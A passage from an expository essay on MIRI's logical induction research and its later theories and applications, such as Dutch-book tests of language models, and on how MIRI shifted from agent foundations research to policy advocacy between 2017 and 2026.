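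Demski called such a reasoner trollable. In a 2018 post, "An Untrollable Mathematician", he presented a solution by his colleague Sam Eisenstat. The reasoner treats the proved sentences it sees as random draws from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence some chance of being drawn. Each draw must be consistent with the earlier ones under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". If φ has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being drawn, its probability stays at one in a thousand or more until a proved sentence contradicts it, because φ itself might come next. The same argument gives "not φ" a minimum probability, which sets a maximum for φ. Nobody can push φ's probability beyond these limits, and the reasoner's beliefs converge whatever the order of the proofs.

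But the distribution is fixed, so this reasoner does not learn from patterns. A thousand proved cases of a general law make the next case more likely only if logic connects them. Logical inductors can learn such patterns, and their prices also converge regardless of the order of the proofs. The simple Bayesian version converges too, but it lacks the pattern learning that made logical induction interesting. MIRI listed the post among its recent work, along with a follow-up on the Bayesian approach.

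### Its place in "Embedded Agency"

From 2018 MIRI used the name "embedded agency" for the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant divide these problems into four areas: making decisions, modelling a world larger than oneself, building trustworthy successors, and keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. Logical uncertainty is one of several problems in the second area. Logical induction, which MIRI had called possibly its most significant result, has a modest place in this account. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as "an early attempt" at a counterpart of Solomonoff induction that allows for mathematical uncertainty, and they take from it the idea of considering only Dutch books that someone could compute quickly.

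Demski gave logical induction a larger role in his essays on rationality. In "Radical Probabilism" (2020), he discussed the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's view that people can rationally change their minds without becoming certain of any new fact. For example, someone may find a claim less plausible after thinking about it for longer. Demski used logical inductors as a worked example because their beliefs shift in this way without leaving predictable errors that a bettor could exploit indefinitely.

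### Theories that built on it or departed from it

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) addressed the problem of actions not taken with a theory in which only the option the agent takes has a reward. They were partly inspired by logical induction and followed the 2016 paper in testing an agent against all hypotheses that a computer can evaluate quickly, but they did not use an inductor's probabilities to choose actions.

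The agent faces one set of options after another and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each time. It also estimates its reward in advance. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory imposes two conditions:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall in those tests grows without limit.

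These conditions solve the simple choice between $5 and $10, where the $10 counts as a reward of 1 and the $5 as 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" predicts a higher reward than an agent that habitually takes the $5 can justifiably expect. The agent therefore has to test the hypothesis, and each time it does, it gets the predicted reward. As a result, it can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and its average reward must rise to 1.

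The theory also covers a choice that a reasoner who knows everything cannot settle. One option pays 1/2 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option on this problem and 0 otherwise. Such a reasoner would know its own choice and so would always prefer the opposite one. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the certain 1/2 almost always.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but no more than its current wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, determines the choice and collects the reward. A small allowance ensures that every hypothesis can eventually bid again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves, far less than the brute-force search of 2016. The guarantees still hold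 only in the long run, and the agent considers only its immediate reward. Oesterheld and colleagues also leave open whether such an agent could have the coherent beliefs of a logical inductor.

Paul Christiano, who had reviewed logical induction for Open Philanthropy, took a different approach at the Alignment Research Center. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies the arguments that make mathematicians confident of a claim without a proof. Its main example is the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N, which grows without limit as N increases.

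Such an argument can be revised. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, until someone notices that one number in each pair is even. For primes that differ by two, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that takes a set of such arguments, returns a best guess, and changes that guess when someone points out a connection between the two events.

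Logical induction does not provide this. As Christiano and colleagues point out, a logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because it had been given the argument. It would rely on such arguments only after they had predicted well in other cases. Benson-Tilsen had given much the same account when David Corfield asked where confidence in a conjecture comes from. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* treats the question as open and lists six properties that a good estimator should have; no known estimator satisfies all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) likewise describes logical inductors as inductive, because they give more weight to algorithms that have done well so far, whereas its own aim is to reason deductively from arguments.

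Mathematicians were still using the 2016 definition ten years later. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) introduces it in a discussion of programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Levine suggests, without proving a new theorem, that a program could use logical induction when no proof is available yet and it needs a degree of confidence about what an unfamiliar opponent will do.

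In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) found a general limitation of theories that assign probabilities to sentences of arithmetic. Several natural proposals produce probabilities that cannot be defined in arithmetic. The most natural weaker version produces probabilities that can be defined in arithmetic but that no program can compute. The values that a logical inductor's prices converge to are also definable but not computable, although a program can compute the price on any given day.

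### Betting against language models

Dewey had said that successful applications to existing AI systems would do most to raise his estimate of MIRI's theory. The closest attempt is Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which borrows the idea of traders with limited abilities and applies it to language models. A trader may bet on at most k logically related claims at the probabilities the model gives. If the model gives a claim 70% in one wording and 55% in another, a trader can sell a bet on the first wording for 70 cents, buy one on the second for 55 cents and keep 15 cents whether or not the claim is true.

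The 2016 criterion forbids only unlimited profit over infinitely many days, so no finite record of a model's answers could show that the model violates it. Dragonevskiy instead measures guaranteed profit on a finite set of claims, and this can be tested.

The experiments used small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters). When all the questions had the same format, the models' probabilities were already close to coherent. Bets across formats, or on a claim and its negation, earned a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Dragonevskiy then trained models against such traders. This cut the profit from negation bets by a factor of about 100, but half of the training runs ended with uninformative probabilities. Adding a penalty for poor calibration fixed this without reducing accuracy. However, part of the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement came from being almost certain of nearly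 everything. Training also did nothing to stop models from stating false facts.

Others have measured the same weakness without starting from logical induction. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) introduced a measure of inconsistency based on arbitrage. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, drew on de Finetti and asked 15 models about future stock returns. One model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two ranges that did not overlap, but 81.67% to the two combined. The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, although accuracy varied much less. Irrelevant details in a question could increase incoherence tenfold.

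These studies show that betting arguments can reveal faults in real AI systems. Most of that usefulness comes from the older theory of Dutch books, and only Dragonevskiy's limited traders draw partly on the 2016 paper. None of this work explains how a language model reasons, and Dewey doubted that MIRI's theory could. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had identified part of the difficulty: logical induction gives neither an upper limit on what a reasoner with given resources can do nor a usable estimate of how much computation a task will need. A theory that gave both could predict the results of some machine learning experiments before anyone ran them.

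### The Riemann hypothesis

Garrabrant and colleagues open the 2016 paper with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes, as an example of a claim with much evidence but no proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

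The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Two tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Lean's mathematical library. Several independent programs then checked the proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

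Neither Claude nor Lean is a logical inductor. Language models grew out of research on neural networks, and proof checkers out of formal logic and type theory. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who expected the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Logical induction concerns what to believe before any such test is available.

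The proof shows that people can build AI systems that do outstanding mathematics without a theory of logical uncertainty. Soares had not claimed that such a theory was needed to make AI capable, and the proof does not refute logical induction as an account of good reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant compare their work to theoretical computer science, where a model that nobody would ever run can explain something about programs that people do run. They add that what makes a model impractical sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it is meant to explain. Nobody has yet shown that Claude's way of forming guesses is similar enough to a logical inductor's for the theorems to help explain it.

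The proof is more directly relevant to MIRI's argument that testing alone cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its designers. Mathematicians could trust this result without understanding how Claude helped find it, because they could check every step. But an AI system's plan for acting in the world rarely comes with a proof that a program can check.

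## How MIRI moved away from this research, and why

MIRI began to divide its research in 2016, before it had published logical induction. According to MIRI (2016), about half of its research would go to a new agenda on machine learning, led by Jessica Taylor. MIRI based the agenda on the assumption that highly capable AI systems would resemble the machine learning systems of the day, and aimed to develop theory that would help people align them. It also hoped the agenda would draw machine learning researchers into alignment work. "Logical Induction" has five authors, two of whom, Taylor and Andrew Critch, moved to the new agenda, while Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen stayed with logical uncertainty and decision theory. MIRI promised a "sizable new logical uncertainty result" in the same update, so the split was not a judgment on logical induction.

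MIRI cut back its work on the short-lived machine-learning agenda in 2017 because, as MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) explains, the problems had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The researchers working on them moved on to other projects, on good terms. MIRI continued its more abstract programme for about seven years after the end of this one, which was the closest to existing AI systems.

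### Less time and more programming

In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI said it was changing course because its senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive sooner than they had expected, a reason it would give again later. Part of their evidence was AlphaGo, a program that went from losing to the weakest Go professionals to dominating the best within months, without any large new idea. MIRI still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035. But an earlier arrival favoured research that could produce results quickly, and made it more likely that the first AGI would share features with existing machine learning systems.

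MIRI started exploratory projects and kept them private, partly because it feared that some results could bring AGI closer. By December 2017, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, it was hiring software engineers to try out ideas in code. It wanted about ten new research staff within two years, most of them engineers.

MIRI's researchers continued to use logical induction. In decision theory, they were replacing proof-based methods with methods based on probability and fixed points, including logical inductors, because most of their recent progress on Vingean reflection had come from such methods. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate, adapted the 2016 paper's methods to predict sequences of data unrelated to logic.

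### The private projects of 2017 to 2020

In November 2018 Soares described the new directions without giving technical details. They grew out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by making many small corrections. The alternative would be transparent to its designers from the start. Soares did not expect it to compete with existing methods on practical tasks any time soon, and guessed that most people outside MIRI would see the work as only of academic interest. MIRI would now keep its research unpublished unless it had a reason to release it.

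Soares presented all this as the same kind of research from a new angle. Agent foundations remained a major focus, and he warned that people who weren't excited about logical inductors probably wouldn't be excited about the new work either. Both lines of research aimed at what he called deconfusion. He made a modest claim for logical induction, saying it gave "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics.

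He also quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member. She recalled that MIRI had been so excited about logical induction that it checked "paranoidly" whether the result was dangerous before releasing it, although the work involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. She wrote that MIRI's efforts would have struck her as mostly inane without the idea of deconfusion, which made her think MIRI was working directly on the critical problem.

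Further results on logical inductors appeared in 2018, but none was as important as the 2016 result. Sam Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen fit logical induction into a Bayesian framework by constructing a prior that relies on a logical inductor's beliefs, which the inductor must keep supplying. MIRI conceded that this was "arguably cheating" and might bring no new benefits. Garrabrant had predicted modest progress in this area for the year, and he rated the published progress as limited. MIRI also published less of its work than he had expected, so his rating shows little about its unpublished progress.

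By December 2020, Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the private projects to make them their main work. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the attempt to find new foundations had "largely failed". He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. The work stopped partly because it was slow. He thought alignment researchers faced a deadline, and that a slow enough project should give way to one with a real chance of shaping the first AGI.

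Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. The institute's research leaders also remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals from elsewhere, so they were not conceding that Dewey had been right to prefer other approaches.

This update concerned the projects begun in 2017, and work on agent foundations continued at MIRI. Garrabrant was developing a new mathematical description of agents and their environments, and Kosoy was working on how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is true. Demski listed his essay "Radical Probabilism" among the highlights of his year. He said it could be seen as merely an explanation of logical induction, but he thought it pointed to an important shift in perspective.

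### From research to public warnings

By 2022 MIRI had no plan of its own for solving alignment. Its leaders saw a little hope in several lines of research and kept funding them, but thought none was promising enough to commit most of the organisation to, as they had done with the private projects. Garrabrant, Demski and others continued their research with this funding.

MIRI then turned to public outreach. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Yudkowsky began this in early 2023 with a TED talk and an article in *Time* magazine that called for a shutdown of advanced AI development. That October, in *Announcing MIRI’s new CEO and leadership team* (2023), MIRI named Malo Bourgon chief executive and described technical research as "no longer our top priority".

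In January 2024, MIRI published a strategy whose first priority was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Communication came second, mainly as a means to that agreement, and research ranked below both. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and some of its staff had found the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. The public and policymakers had also responded better to warnings about extinction than MIRI had expected. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

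One staff member dissented in the strategy document. This person thought research was MIRI's real strength in the medium and long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help it produce theory for safety standards.

### The end of the Agent Foundations team

The team, which Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in its newsletter that rapid progress in AI had made them increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding and MIRI as its legal and financial sponsor. They decided to part ways instead, and praised the team's "stellar work".

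Demski described the same event more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), writing that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month. Discussions about the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

People inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to continue roughly the same research, and he planned to. His main subject was tiling agents, the study of when an agent that can modify itself will keep certain properties, such as those that make it safe. He sees this as a problem of trust, like Vingean reflection, the area where logical induction had been most useful to MIRI. He hoped to learn when AI systems will want to preserve safety properties and when people can justifiably trust those systems.

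The decision surprised some readers of the newsletter. One argued that a pause in AI development is valuable because of what people do with the extra time, so an organisation campaigning for a pause should want to sponsor research on the problems people would have to solve during it. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. The employee personally thought it good that agent foundations research existed, but wrote that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves.

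This reply explains MIRI's choice but doesn't answer the objection. If the research's only problem were lack of time, a long enough pause would solve it. Soares and Yudkowsky had a further reason, which MIRI had mentioned in its January strategy. They thought people should find ways to make humans smarter before trying to align smarter-than-human AI. The objector had anticipated this answer too, arguing that those smarter people would presumably want to inherit as much earlier work as possible.

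Others thought the separation might be good for the research. An independent group could set its own agenda and raise money from funders who disagreed with MIRI's politics. One supporter had drafted an open letter against the decision but adopted this view after talking to the team. Funding was harder to find than the supporter had hoped. A new organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network, applied for a grant on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received relatively little, so individuals had to apply separately.

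### The authors and MIRI up to late 2026

Of the five authors, Garrabrant worked on agent foundations at MIRI the longest. He left with the team to become an independent researcher. Benson-Tilsen joined MIRI's research staff in 2017 and kept working on logical induction there. Taylor's agenda wound down that year. Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources in 2019, according to MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), and applied it to cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. He also co-authored the 2020 research agenda ARCHES.

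Soares moved furthest from the mathematics. He became MIRI's president and, with Yudkowsky, wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that artificial superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that in October 2026 Soares put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at above 50%.

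MIRI now has a communications team and a governance team. The governance team has drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence and studies how governments could verify each other's compliance. MIRI (2025) also mentioned "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". In autumn 2026, the work featured on MIRI's website included a memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance and a new channel for AI news and analysis.

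Lack of money does not seem to explain the change. MIRI needed no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) attributes this to large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and to MIRI's reduced ambitions in alignment research. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the 2025 fundraiser fell short of its target, but in early 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

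MIRI's leaders describe the earlier research as a serious attempt at a problem that nobody has solved. One employee, speaking only personally, went further, calling the Agent Foundations team a clear success for its time and saying its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The same employee thought the later private project had been the right bet, though essentially nothing came of it.

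### Too slow, or never likely to help?

MIRI says it moved away from this research because it was too slow for the time left. Soares gave this reason in 2020 for dropping the private projects, and MIRI gave it again in 2024 on behalf of both him and Yudkowsky. Demski partly agrees, but blames some of the slowness on secrecy. In his experience, private research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and he thinks this held MIRI back significantly. He added that MIRI's researchers had always supposed a good enough result would lead to something, although it was never clear to him what. Garrabrant's decision to continue independently suggests that he, too, still considered the work worth doing.

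However, slow progress is weak evidence for this explanation. Research that could never apply to real AI systems would also seem to progress too slowly, and the people doing it would struggle to tell the difference. Soares allowed for something like this in 2020 when he listed a flaw in the theory among the possible causes of failure. He was writing about the private projects, but in 2018 he had described them as continuous with agent foundations.

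Other statements more directly support the view that the approach was unlikely to apply to real systems. Taylor's 2016 agenda was based on the assumption that advanced AI would resemble existing machine learning, and MIRI came to think this more likely in 2017. The assumption has held up well. In ARCHES, Critch and his co-author identified a practical gap in logical induction, which cannot predict how much computation a task will take. Yudkowsky had never expected the complicated parts of MIRI's solutions to carry over to real AI systems.

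None of the three rejected the theory. In 2017 Taylor was still working with Garrabrant and Eisenstat on what could go wrong inside ideal reasoners. Critch called for a better theory of the same general kind, and Yudkowsky expected the benefit to come from stating the problems clearly.

The two explanations overlap, because the value of the research depended on when it arrived. Soares had hoped that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI people built first, and the private projects were meant to supply an alternative to gradient descent. Companies then used gradient descent to build highly capable systems before MIRI had an alternative to offer. After that, a theory of ideal reasoning could help either by explaining how neural networks reason, which Dewey had doubted it would do, or by guiding people who stopped and started again on different foundations. More time would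 have helped with the second, so MIRI can fairly argue that it ran out of time, but the critics were right to doubt that the theory would apply to the systems people would build.

That judgment concerns the whole programme and is much weaker evidence about logical induction. MIRI did not cite a fault in the theorem as a reason for any of these decisions. The project that Soares said had largely failed was separate, and because MIRI never published its details, outsiders cannot tell how much it relied on the 2016 result. The retreat does affect the result's future. Dewey argued in 2017 that few others would do this research if MIRI stopped, and the people who know it best now have to find their own funding.
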